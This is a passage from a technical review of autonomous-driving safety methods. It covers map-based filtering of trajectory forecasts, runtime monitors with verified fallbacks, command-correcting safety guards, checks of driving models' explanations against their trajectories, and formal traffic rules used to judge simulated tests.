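Newer networks still produce off-road forecasts. When Abouelazm and colleagues repeated the test on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2, HPTR's off-road rate rose from 1.5% to 66%. In *LAMP*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured five established forecasters on unmodified roads and counted all six forecasts per scene. Between 6% and 10% of the forecasts left the drivable area. About a third failed a stricter test that also checked traffic rules, such as whether the lanes on the path connect.

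### How KI-PMF filters forecasts

Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and colleagues (2023), in *KI-PMF*, took a different approach, partly within the KI Wissen project. Their network cannot invent a path, and can only choose from a list that a fixed procedure has already filtered. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, collect a set of paths from recorded driving, keeping only those that a vehicle could physically follow. One version has 2,800 paths, spaced so that neighbouring paths are at most about 2 metres apart.
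2. For each car in a new scene, move the whole set to the car's position and turn it to match the direction of the nearest lane.
3. Take the lane centrelines from the map and widen them by the lane width, which gives polygons that cover the road.
4. Delete every path that has even one point outside the road.
5. Let the network, which builds on LaneGCN, give each remaining path a probability, using the movement of nearby traffic and the lanes the car could reach. The most probable paths become the forecast.

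An implementation should follow the written description rather than the printed pseudocode, which deletes a path if it intersects a polygon. That would remove the paths on the road and keep the others. The lane polygons should also be merged before the test, because a path that changes lanes does not lie entirely within either lane.

The filter takes 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds per scene with four polygons, so it is easily fast enough to run on board. Drivable-area compliance was 0.99. A filter that deletes every off-road path should reach 1.00, and the difference may come from places where the widened centrelines do not match the benchmark's own map of the road. Vivekanandan and colleagues give no compliance figure for LaneGCN, but do compare its accuracy with that of their best version:

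| | LaneGCN | KI-PMF |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast: average error | 1.71 m | 1.62 m |
| One forecast: final error | 3.78 m | 3.41 m |
| One forecast: miss rate | 67% | 71% |
| Six forecasts: average error | 0.90 m | 1.12 m |
| Six forecasts: final error | 1.77 m | 1.87 m |
| Six forecasts: miss rate | 26% | 21% |

This comparison probably makes KI-PMF look better against LaneGCN than it should. KI-PMF's results come from Argoverse's validation scenes, but the errors given for LaneGCN with one forecast are identical to those that Song and colleagues list for the separate test scenes, which seem to be harder. Bahari and colleagues measured errors of only 1.35 and 2.98 metres for LaneGCN on original Argoverse scenes. With six forecasts, Song and colleagues report a miss rate of 16% for LaneGCN, which is better than KI-PMF's 21%. The filter keeps forecasts on the road, but it probably reduces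 accuracy somewhat, whether the model makes one forecast or six.

Much of this loss comes from the fixed set of paths. Even if the network always picked the best path in the set, the average error would still be 0.79 metres. The filter also discards nearly 48% of the 2,800 paths, which would leave about 1,450 to cover everything a car might do. Vivekanandan and colleagues propose switching between several sets to suit the scene.

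### Impossible, illegal and unusual forecasts

A filter can safely reject physically impossible forecasts, but it must keep those that are only illegal, because people break rules. In the motorway recordings described earlier, 37% of vehicles broke the safe-distance rule at least once, and a filter that assumed compliance would have rejected the paths those vehicles actually took.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at a crossing where the pedestrian light is red, and the ego vehicle is approaching at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The forecaster gives a 90% probability that the pedestrian will wait and a 10% probability that they will walk out at 1.5 m/s. A legal filter deletes the second path. The planner then plans only for the waiting pedestrian, so the vehicle keeps its speed.

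The pedestrian then steps out when the vehicle is 20 metres away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², it reaches the crossing 1.8 seconds later, still travelling at 23 km/h. By then the pedestrian is 2.7 metres into the road, directly in front of the vehicle. If the planner had kept the 10% forecast and slowed to 10 m/s on the approach, the vehicle would have stopped after 13 metres.

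A check should also keep unusual forecasts, such as a car stopping in the middle of an empty road. KI-PMF's filter is too strict about forecasts that leave the road, because drivers skid onto verges, park on pavements and turn into driveways that the map leaves out. If a car is already on the verge, the filter could delete every path forecast for it. The planner would then need a substitute, such as the car's reachable set.

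| Forecast | Status | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A car at 20 m/s turns with a radius of 5 m, which needs ten times the grip of dry tyres | Impossible | Replace with the closest path the car could drive |
| A pedestrian crosses on red | Illegal | Keep, with its probability |
| A car drives onto the verge | Unusual, often illegal | Keep, unless something solid is in the way |
| A car stops in an empty road | Unusual | Keep, with its probability |

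I suggest replacing an impossible forecast rather than deleting it, because it may still reflect what the driver is about to do. If the forecaster assigns a 40% probability to a right turn too tight for the car to make, the driver may well be about to turn right. Deleting that path and rescaling the probabilities of the others would leave the planner with a forecast that the car will almost certainly go straight on.

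Published methods often mix these categories. Song and colleagues list both speed limits and turning circles as constraints on their forecasts. Abouelazm and colleagues' network allows only legal driving directions, so it cannot forecast a wrong-way driver. Han and colleagues count rule-breaking paths as infeasible in their stricter score, which therefore penalises a forecaster for correctly predicting an illegal turn. An assessor who reads that forecasts are "100% feasible" should ask which rules the method treats as physical limits.

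Keeping forecasts of illegal movements can also make a vehicle too cautious. If it braked for every pedestrian who could conceivably step out, it would make little progress in a city. The planner therefore has to weigh each forecast by its probability and the harm it could lead to. A learned network supplies the probability, since estimating how likely an illegal path is requires traffic data, while physical limits can rule out a path without such data.

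### Predicting that somebody will break a rule

The reachable-set tool SPOT assumes that a road user obeys the rules until it detects a violation. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021) argue that detection can come too late, for example when a driver runs a red light. They trained networks to predict violations.

Gressenbuch and Althoff used the highD motorway recordings and three of the formal rules described earlier: safe distance, no unnecessary braking and speed limits. The inputs cover the last 1.6 seconds and include robustness values, so the network can detect when a driver's margin is shrinking. The network predicts whether the driver will be breaking the rule at each of the next 20 time steps, which cover four seconds in total. They compared this with the more obvious method of forecasting a trajectory and then checking it against the rule.

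| Rule | Share of time steps in violation | Direct prediction compared with forecasting first |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 37% | About equal |
| Safe distance | 11% | Better |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.02% | Better up to 2.4 s ahead, then worse |

Speeding was the easiest violation to predict, because motorway speeds change slowly and a driver who is speeding now will probably still be speeding in four seconds. Unnecessary braking is more like the sudden violations that motivated the work, and the networks predicted almost no cases of it more than about two seconds ahead. It is also rare. In 10,000 time steps there would be about two violations, so a network that wrongly flagged only 1% of the other steps would raise 100 false alarms for at most two correct ones. Motorway recordings contain no red lights or pedestrian crossings, so the method remains untested on the cases where it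 would be most useful.

Given these results, it would be safer to use such predictions only to add forecasts. If the network predicts a violation, the planner can prepare for it earlier, but a prediction of compliance should not remove the illegal path from the list of forecasts.

### Filtering afterwards or building the limits in

A filter that runs after the forecast works with any forecaster, including one whose supplier does not reveal its design. A sudden rise in rejections also suggests that the forecaster is performing poorly. But if all six forecasts leave the road, the filter has nothing to pass on. KI-PMF makes this less likely by filtering thousands of candidates before the network selects from them.

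Abouelazm and colleagues built the limits into HPTR's output instead. Their program searches the map for every direction the car may take and finds the left and right edges of the road in each. At every point along the way, the network outputs a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the path's position between the two edges, so the path cannot go outside them. The network also predicts an acceleration for each time step, and a final calculation turns the path and accelerations into a trajectory.

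On the bent roads, this cut the off-road rate from 66% to 1%. The final error rose from 1.71 to 1.82 metres with six forecasts, but fell from 5.60 to 5.51 metres with one. On left U-turns, which did not appear in the training data, the final error with one forecast fell from 30 to 8 metres. A small loss of accuracy with six forecasts seems to be common. *PBP* (2023) had the highest drivable-area compliance on the Argoverse leaderboard, but was slightly less accurate with six forecasts than the top entries, most of which combined several models.

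None of the new network's forecasts broke the limits on acceleration and turning radius. However, those limits do not depend on each other, so they would allow a car at 72 km/h to turn with a radius of 3.3 metres, which needs about 15 times the grip that tyres have on a dry road. A separate friction check is therefore still worth running.

A weaker way to build knowledge into a model is a soft constraint, which is a penalty applied during training. *SV-WAM* (2026) applies one to the ego vehicle's plan, and the penalty grows as the vehicle's outline approaches or crosses the edge of the road.

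All of these methods depend on the map. If roadworks move traffic onto a temporary lane outside the mapped road, a forecaster that has followed the cars ahead may predict the new route correctly, but a filter would then delete that forecast. A network with the old road edges built in could not predict the new route and would output a plausible path down the closed lane instead. The filter's error would be easier to notice because its rejections would suddenly increase.

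Even small map errors matter when real failures are rare. Bahari and colleagues found that over 90% of the off-road forecasts on unmodified roads came from errors in the benchmark's map, so nearly all alarms there would have been false. Abouelazm and colleagues could not find road edges in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenes (about 700 of 250,000) because of gaps and missing lanes in the map. KI-PMF's lead author has since moved away from strict map filters. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) selects candidate paths without the map, because depending on it strictly would carry perception errors into the forecast. It uses the map only at a later stage.

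A simple safeguard is to compare the map with where vehicles have just driven. If several cars have recently passed through an area that the map marks as off-road, the map is probably out of date, and the filter should stop deleting paths there.

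## Checking and correcting the driving decision on board

A planner can use an object list and a set of forecasts to choose a trajectory or driving command. The last chance to catch a mistake is just before the vehicle acts on that choice.

In most on-board designs, a learned planner proposes a driving decision, a simpler monitor checks it, and a fallback takes over if it fails the check. The monitor and the fallback can be short, verifiable programs, even if nobody can verify the network. But if they use the planner's object list, they share its perception errors.

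### One control cycle

At ten cycles per second, everything has to fit into 100 milliseconds. The times below are an illustrative budget:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the object list, the vehicle's speed and position, and the planner's newest proposal | 5 ms |
| 2. Assume that the vehicle follows the proposal for one cycle, and compute a fallback manoeuvre from that point to a safe state | 20 ms |
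| 3. Check the proposal and its fallback against vehicle dynamics, the space other road users could reach, and traffic rules | 50 ms |
| 4. If both pass, accept the proposal and store the new fallback. If not, correct the proposal, try another, or start the fallback stored in the last cycle | 5 ms |
| 5. Send the steering, throttle and brake commands | 5 ms |
| Reserve | 15 ms |

Published timings suggest that checking is feasible. *SanDRA*, the system in which a language model proposes actions, took an average of 33 milliseconds to verify them on a desktop computer, with a standard deviation of 18 milliseconds. Some checks would therefore exceed a 50-millisecond limit, so the monitor has to treat a late answer as a rejection. The planner can run more slowly than the monitor because the monitor can recheck the latest proposal against new objects in every cycle.

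### A safe way out before each new plan

The stored fallback is needed because a plan can be harmless for the next moment but leave the vehicle unable to avoid a crash afterwards. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, where it can brake at 5 m/s² and needs 40 metres to stop. A lorry is standing 62 metres ahead, and the planner has not reacted to it. In this simplified example, the monitor runs every half second, in which the vehicle covers 10 metres.

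| Distance to the lorry | Needed to continue for one cycle and then stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 50 m | Accept, and store the new fallback |
| 52 m | 50 m | Accept, and store the new fallback |
| 42 m | 50 m | Reject, and start the stored fallback |

The vehicle brakes at 42 metres and stops 2 metres short of the lorry. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next half second would have accepted the third proposal too. With 32 metres left, the vehicle would then have hit the lorry at 32 km/h, even under full braking.

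Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff developed this method for city traffic in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). Their monitor accepts a new plan only if a verified fallback can follow it. The vehicle starts with a safe fallback and gives it up only when it has another, so by induction it always has one. Each fallback must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place or, on a motorway, following the car ahead under a provably correct cruise controller.

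Pek and colleagues tested the monitor on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is a hard test of whether the monitor catches dangerous plans, but it shows little about false alarms, because intervention is justified with such a planner. The monitor's guarantee, like the earlier ones based on reachable sets, covers only accidents that the ego vehicle would cause.

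### Moving the command to the nearest permitted one

A monitor can also change the command itself and leave the rest of the drive to the planner. The safety guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, whose steering cap came up earlier, attaches to a trained end-to-end network. The network outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One is for speed, where 1 is full throttle and −1 is full braking, and the other is for steering. Five rules set limits on them:

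- **Obstacles:** do not drive into anything solid on the planned path.
- **Speed:** keep to the limit.
- **Red lights:** stop if the vehicle can no longer continue safely.
- **Pedestrians:** give way to anyone in, or about to enter, the space ahead.
- **Steering:** turn less sharply at higher speeds.

The obstacle rule applies only to objects within a corridor around the planned path, so cars parked at the kerb do not trigger it. The rule uses camera detections and, separately, radar returns from any solid object, even one the network does not recognise.

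For a red light at distance *d*, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop in time, √(2*ad*), where *a* is the assumed deceleration. It subtracts the current speed and divides by a scaling constant. The result, limited to the range −1 to 1, is the highest speed command allowed. If several rules apply, the guard applies the strictest limit.

The guard then replaces the proposed pair of numbers with the nearest permitted pair by straight-line distance. It solves this as an optimisation problem, but capping each number separately gives the same result because each rule limits only one of the two.

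Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s with 10 metres to go, the assumed braking is 5 m/s² and the scaling constant is 5 m/s. The highest safe speed is √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s, so the limit on the speed command is (10 − 12)/5 = −0.4. The network outputs a speed command of 0.3 and a steering command of 0.05. The guard changes the speed command to −0.4, which is 40% braking, and leaves the steering command unchanged.

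If full braking gives 8 m/s², 40% braking gives 3.2 m/s², but the car needs 7.2 m/s² to stop within 10 metres. The guard brakes harder as the car gets closer, but with these numbers the car still reaches the line at about 24 km/h and stops about 4 metres past it. With a scaling constant of 1 m/s, the guard would brake fully at once and the car would reach the line at about 5 km/h. Whether the car stops in time therefore depends on this constant and on the buffer that the guard subtracts from the distance, although Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections safe by construction and not the product of a tuned threshold.

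Capping the braking and steering commands separately also does not account for the tire grip they share, so braking hard without changing the steering could make the car slide in a wet bend.

### What the guard gained and what it cost

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on TFv6, one of the best learned drivers on Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one has familiar objects and layouts and the other has unfamiliar ones. The success rate is the share of routes the car completes cleanly, while the driving score measures progress and deducts points for each infraction.

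| Test | Measure | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive, mostly familiar scenarios | Success rate | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Bench2Drive, mostly familiar scenarios | Driving score | 94.5 | 89 |

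The reported 15% gain in success rate is a relative increase on the unfamiliar routes, equal to 10.6 percentage points. The driving score was practically unchanged on those routes and fell on the others. Collisions with pedestrians fell the most in relative terms, by a reported 53%, from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. Collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The Fail2Drive scores for TFv6 alone come from the public leaderboard, while those with the guard come from the researchers' own runs, so the set-up could account for a small part of any difference.

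The guard prevented collisions by slowing the car. The share of routes with an infraction for driving too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes because it penalises a stalled car much as it penalises a crash. An assessor should ask for separate figures for collisions and delays.

### Choosing another plan

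A car cannot get past a blocked lane by slowing down. It needs a different plan, which it can get by having the planner generate several proposals or by constructing a new one.

*SanDRA* does the first. The language model ranks three actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane, and the monitor takes the first one it can verify. In one example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. The top-ranked action is to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The monitor computes the states the car could reach without a collision, and after 2.4 seconds there are none, so it rejects the action. The second action, moving right at constant speed, fails too. The third, slowing down in lane, is physically safe.

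Across 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the three actions passed a collision check 99.8% of the time. The language model may not be needed, though, because GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds per decision, and the verification program could test all twelve combinations of speed and lane in less time. The model might still be better at choosing among the safe actions.

Alternatively, the monitor can change the planner's own scoring. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026), a network assigns a cost to each candidate trajectory, and an external rule monitor can raise the cost of a forbidden one to the maximum. The planner then avoids it without retraining. However, if every trajectory is forbidden, they all have the maximum cost and the planner still outputs one. The planner also blends similar trajectories into a final one that it does not score again, so a monitor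 should check that final trajectory too.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) constructs new plans. It adds a separate detection module and a rule-based check to an existing driver. If the check rejects all of the driver's proposals, a vision-language model uses the camera images to pick one of fifteen manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. A program fills in the distances and speeds, and the check tests the result. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and may choose again, up to three calls in total. If nothing passes, the vehicle brakes.

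The developers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, and measured the average over both halves of Fail2Drive:

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rule-based check, then braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| The same, with separate perception | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| The same, with new manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

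Checking the driving decision and braking removed almost 80% of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes because it often stood still. Better perception reduced collisions and increased route completion. The new manoeuvres got more cars to their destination but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking, because the cars kept moving.

The check is lenient. A trajectory scores zero if it leads to a collision within the next few seconds or ends off the road. Otherwise its score is an average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5) and lane keeping (2), and it passes at 0.43 or more. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test against another vehicle but makes full progress in its lane scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. This score is useful for ranking plans, but a safety check should not let progress make up for a dangerously short time to collision. If the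 time-to-collision failure involves a pedestrian, the check rejects the trajectory outright.

Stricter thresholds also have a drawback. On 34 routes, raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.84 cut collisions from 0.059 per route to zero but raised timeouts from 2 to 12. At the higher threshold, a complete failure on any one of the three measures leads to rejection.

The vision-language model took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer, and the simulator paused until it did. A real car at 14 m/s would travel 66 metres in that time. The results therefore support using such a model to free a car that has already stopped, but not to handle an emergency.

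On the unfamiliar Fail2Drive routes, *AutoAgent0* raised the success rate of another strong driver, BridgeDrive, from 75.0% to 85.3%. The simple guard achieved a similar gain with TFv6 without a language model. On familiar routes, though, AutoAgent0 left BridgeDrive's results about the same, while the guard made TFv6's slightly worse. For a builder, it seems sensible to start with a verified fallback, then correct the command where a small change is enough, and search for new manoeuvres only once the vehicle has stopped safely.

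### Checking a model against its own explanation

Some newer driving models output a short explanation with each trajectory, such as "change lane to the left because the traffic ahead is slow". A monitor can also check the trajectory against this explanation. If the explanation describes a lane change but the trajectory stays in lane, one of the two is probably wrong.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 such pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. People first judged whether each explanation was usable, meaning it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third were unusable, mostly because they cited things the camera images did not support. Only 16 of 42 explanations for lane changes were usable, compared with 40 of 52 for following another car.

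Of the 100 usable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign.

To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the explanation and the trajectory. The model misread raw coordinates on bends. In one scene, according to the explanation, the car would move slightly left, but it ended up 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane centre, it had moved left. With lane positions added to the input, the best model found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

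As a safety monitor, the same version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The general-purpose language models were also slow, with one taking 3.75 seconds per check and another 30. A specialised model that only chooses among fixed answers took about 0.1 seconds, but falsely flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. All of these tests ran on recorded outputs, and people had already removed the unusable explanations, which would not happen on the road.

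A trajectory can also match its explanation when both are wrong. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a program that rewards agreement between the model's stated reasoning and its chosen action. The two agreed in 97% of test scenes, but the action was correct in only 80%.

### Where stated facts have to enter the planner

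An explanation can match the trajectory without having influenced it. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats match and influence separately. A vision-language model listed facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. The researchers then used these facts in two ways with Drive-JEPA, a learned planner that they left unchanged.

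In the first, they gave the facts as extra inputs to two learned components that chose or generated paths. Removing the facts changed one component's choice in more than a third of the scenes, so that component was using them. But the facts did not measurably improve either component's driving.

In the second, a program used the facts as rules and deleted every candidate path that contradicted one, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light. This raised the planner's score on a set of difficult scenes from 41.2 to 43.6. Each change could be traced to a particular fact, which helps anyone who later has to investigate a decision.

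The facts themselves may not have caused the improvement. As a control, Jain and colleagues changed the path in the same scenes without using any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2), so the difference could be chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage over the matching control was 3.6 points, and the interval (1.7 to 5.6) excluded zero. Stated facts therefore seem to be better used in explicit rules, provided the facts are correct. The vision-language model's facts were often wrong. It missed about a third of red lights in real images, and simulation confirmed the stated reason for only 40% of the changes.

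### What manufacturers describe

Companies describe similar arrangements in less detail than the research papers do. When NVIDIA presented its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026, it described a learned end-to-end stack that does the driving and a classical stack that runs alongside it as a guardrail. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them and returns control to the classical stack when confidence in the reasoning model is low. This makes the evaluator as critical to safety as either stack. If it relied on the network's confidence, it would accept a wrong plan whenever the network's confidence in that plan was high.

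Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second on-board computer that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails, and independent collision-avoidance systems that monitor the road immediately ahead and behind. Mobileye, which supplies technology for robotaxis, published a design in 2024 with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. If the guardian rejects the primary system's output, the vehicle uses the fallback's output instead. Neither document reports results, so they are evidence that the industry takes the approach seriously but not of how well any one monitor works.

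### When the correction causes the danger

A monitor can reject every available action. In the junction example from *SanDRA*, slowing down in lane was physically safe but failed the check once traffic rules were included. The car was too fast and too close to the vehicle ahead to restore the safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. The system then made an emergency stop, which it treats as a justified exception. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report a similar case in which the network plans a path into the oncoming lane, the guard finds no permitted command and the car stops. In the simulator this leads to a timeout, but on a real road a car that had already crossed the centre line would be standing in front of oncoming traffic.

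Checking for a fallback before accepting each plan should prevent such dead ends, but only if the forecasts of other drivers' movements are cautious enough. In simulated motorway drives, SanDRA had no collisions when it allowed for everything other drivers could lawfully do. When it considered only their most likely movements, it crashed in one of 30 drives in dense traffic, even with traffic rules included in the check and frequent emergency braking.

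Needless braking is more common. SanDRA used its fallback in 4% to 8% of time steps when the check left out traffic rules. Adding the rules raised that share to about 26% and reduced the distance the car covered by roughly a fifth to a quarter, partly because many simulations began with the car already too close to the one ahead, so the monitor had to brake first to create a gap.

The car then accelerated to make up for lost time, and this cycle of braking and accelerating can repeat when the planner aims for something the monitor forbids. Suppose the monitor requires a gap of 50 metres, but the planner has learned to follow at 45. The planner closes the gap, the monitor brakes until the gap exceeds 50 metres, and the planner speeds up again. Passengers feel repeated braking, which drivers behind cannot predict. The monitor could release the brakes only at a larger gap, say 60 metres, but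 the planner would still close it again. It is better to give the planner the limit so that it aims for a permitted gap from the start.

Requiring several alarms in a row also makes a monitor steadier, but the monitor then misses more mismatches. When Yu and colleagues required two consecutive alarms from one of their monitors, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. For an obstacle directly ahead, waiting for a second alarm would also reduce the distance left for braking.

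Stopping is not always safe either. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 25 m/s. The monitor commands full braking at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The cars collide after 2.7 seconds, with the one behind travelling about 40 km/h faster. If the ego vehicle had braked at 4 m/s², the gap would never have fallen below 14 metres. The driver behind would be to blame under most traffic rules, but the monitor can avoid the crash by braking only as hard as the obstacle ahead requires. Standing still on a level crossing or just past a blind bend is also unsafe.

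In *AutoAgent0*, the last-resort braking manoeuvre is exempt from the check that every other manoeuvre must pass. Making an emergency brake wait for approval would be worse than braking without the check, but the manoeuvre still needs checking. A developer can verify it in advance for each type of road and exclude places where the vehicle must not stop.

A fallback that moves the vehicle can do more harm than one that keeps it still. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor collision, but the vehicle had failed to recognise that a person was underneath it.

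## Using formal rules to judge simulated tests

A simulator can put a driving function through scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to record, which lets developers find dangerous fallbacks before they occur on the road. Someone then has to decide whether each run was acceptable, and an invented scene has no recorded human drive for comparison. Formal rules solve this problem because software can evaluate them on any trajectory.

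### Deriving scenes from a rule

Most rules have the form "if this situation arises, the vehicle must do that". Testers can build scenes from the first half and use the second to judge whether the vehicle passes. Every scene then triggers the rule, whereas the motorway recordings never triggered the emergency-lane rule.

In *What does AI need to know to drive*, Grundt, Rakow and colleagues (2025) judge simulated tests at the German Aerospace Center using rules written as Traffic Sequence Charts, a graphical language with a precise logical meaning. One rule requires a car approaching an obstacle in the rain to allow for reduced friction when it brakes. Their software generates scenes with rain and an obstacle, leaves the braking to the function under test, and checks the braking with a monitor derived from the same chart. If the software cannot generate any scene, either the chart contradicts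 itself or the simulator lacks something the chart requires, such as rain.

Scenes can also come from a standard such as ISO 34502, which lists 24 critical motorway scenarios. These combine three types of road section, two ego manoeuvres (keeping or changing lane) and four actions by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating). Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) wrote all 24 as formulas in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*. In their cut-in formula, the other vehicle starts outside the ego vehicle's lane, the two later come closer than the RSS safe distance, and at about that time the other vehicle is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. Each scenario must also begin safely, which excludes cases where the vehicles were too close from the start.

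They tested seven of the formulas on the highD motorway recordings, using 32,398 pairs of cars in which a safe situation became dangerous. Formulas that followed the standard's wording matched 74.2% of these pairs (their recall). A looser version matched 96.1%, partly because it counted a braking car as decelerating even if it was not slower than the ego vehicle. Precision was necessarily 100%, because every formula contains the definition of danger used to select the pairs. The recall figures therefore show that the scenarios cover most situations that RSS counts as dangerous, which may differ from what a human observer would call dangerous.

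The number of scenarios found also depends on how they are defined. Earlier studies of the same recordings found 144, 1,017 or 7,219 cut-ins. Reimann and colleagues found 9,364 with a looser formula, partly because it includes cars that move in behind the ego vehicle.

### Searching for a violation

A scenario formula leaves many numbers unspecified, such as the size of the gap and the speed of the other car. A search program can adjust these numbers to lower the robustness value until it becomes negative, rather than trying them at random.

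Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when another car cuts in. The function under test always responds by braking at 2 m/s² for three seconds and then holding its speed of 24 m/s. The rule is R_G1, which requires a safe distance once the three-second grace period ends. With Reimann and colleagues' RSS parameters (a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the other car), the search might go like this:

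| Step | Other car's speed | Gap at cut-in | Gap after 3 s | Safe distance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | 30.5 m | +9.5 m |
| 1 | 27 m/s | 35 m | 35 m | 30.5 m | +4.5 m |
| 1 | 26 m/s | 40 m | 37 m | 33.8 m | +3.2 m |
| 2 | 26 m/s | 35 m | 32 m | 33.8 m | −1.8 m |
| 2 | 25 m/s | 40 m | 34 m | 37.0 m | −3.0 m |

In the first step, slowing the other car lowers the value more than shortening the gap does, so the search continues from there. In the second step, both changes produce a violation.

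The function is at fault here, because braking at 2.5 m/s² would have left almost 7 metres to spare in the last scene. But a search can also find scenes that no driver could handle, such as a car that cuts in 2 metres ahead and brakes fully. Testers should therefore repeat each failed run with a reference response, such as immediate full braking, and set aside any run in which that also fails. A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, because the search may have stopped at a point where every small change raises the value.

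In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used a guided search to test Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. They judged each run by whether the car collided, stood still for too long or did not complete its mission, not by traffic rules. They built 712 starting scenes by combining changes of driving situation, extracted from Apollo's code, with the behaviour of one other vehicle. From these, the search produced 20,635 tests and 520 failures, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and the failures from those four disappeared.

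In one of these cases, Apollo calculated a new route just after the front of the car crossed the line at a stop sign. Apollo then treated the situation as ordinary lane following. In lane following, it never removes the virtual wall it places at a stop sign, so the car stood there indefinitely. The faulty condition could be found because Apollo's planner is hand-written. A search could reveal the same behaviour in a learned planner, but there would be no line of code to correct.

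In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found four distinct faults, 40% as many as the full method. Removing either the guided search or the structured starting scenes from the full method reduced the number of faults found by 30%. That reduction could be due to chance, because there were so few faults and apparently only one run per method.

A formal rule would have caught a car that runs a stop sign without hitting anything, which none of the three failure criteria detects. It would also have guided the search better. Kim and colleagues' score uses the average distance to the other vehicle, which hardly changes if the two cars nearly touch for a moment, whereas the rule's robustness value uses the worst moment.

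### Testing planners on traffic signs

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) combines automatic checkers for 34 signs in the Russian traffic code with scenes in which obeying the sign takes a deliberate decision. For a no-entry sign, the forbidden road is the shorter way to the destination. For a give-way sign, a convoy sets off on the main road just as the ego vehicle arrives. The test has 5,800 scenes, and a run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

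Eight standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of runs, averaged over the 29 types of scene. CaRL reached its destination most often (74% of runs) but had the lowest success rate, so reaching the destination is weak evidence that a planner obeys signs. The low scores are less surprising given that the planners had no explicit access to the rules and that five of the eight are versions of a simple formula for following the car ahead.

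Smirnova and colleagues then retrained one planner, PlanT-2, on simulated drives that had passed the checkers, and gave it the signs as an input. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. It violated the sign in only 3.4% of runs, and in most of its failures it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination.

To test whether the planner was using the signs, the researchers replaced each one with an anonymous object in 580 of the scenes. The success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, which is strong evidence that the planner was using them. However, with the signs visible, the planner violated them in 9.7% of these scenes, nearly three times the rate in the full test. The paper does not explain the difference.

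### Was the added knowledge needed?

Grundt and colleagues, whose work grew out of KI Wissen, designed a procedure to test whether the knowledge developers put into a model is correctly formalised, whether the model uses it, and whether the model needed it.

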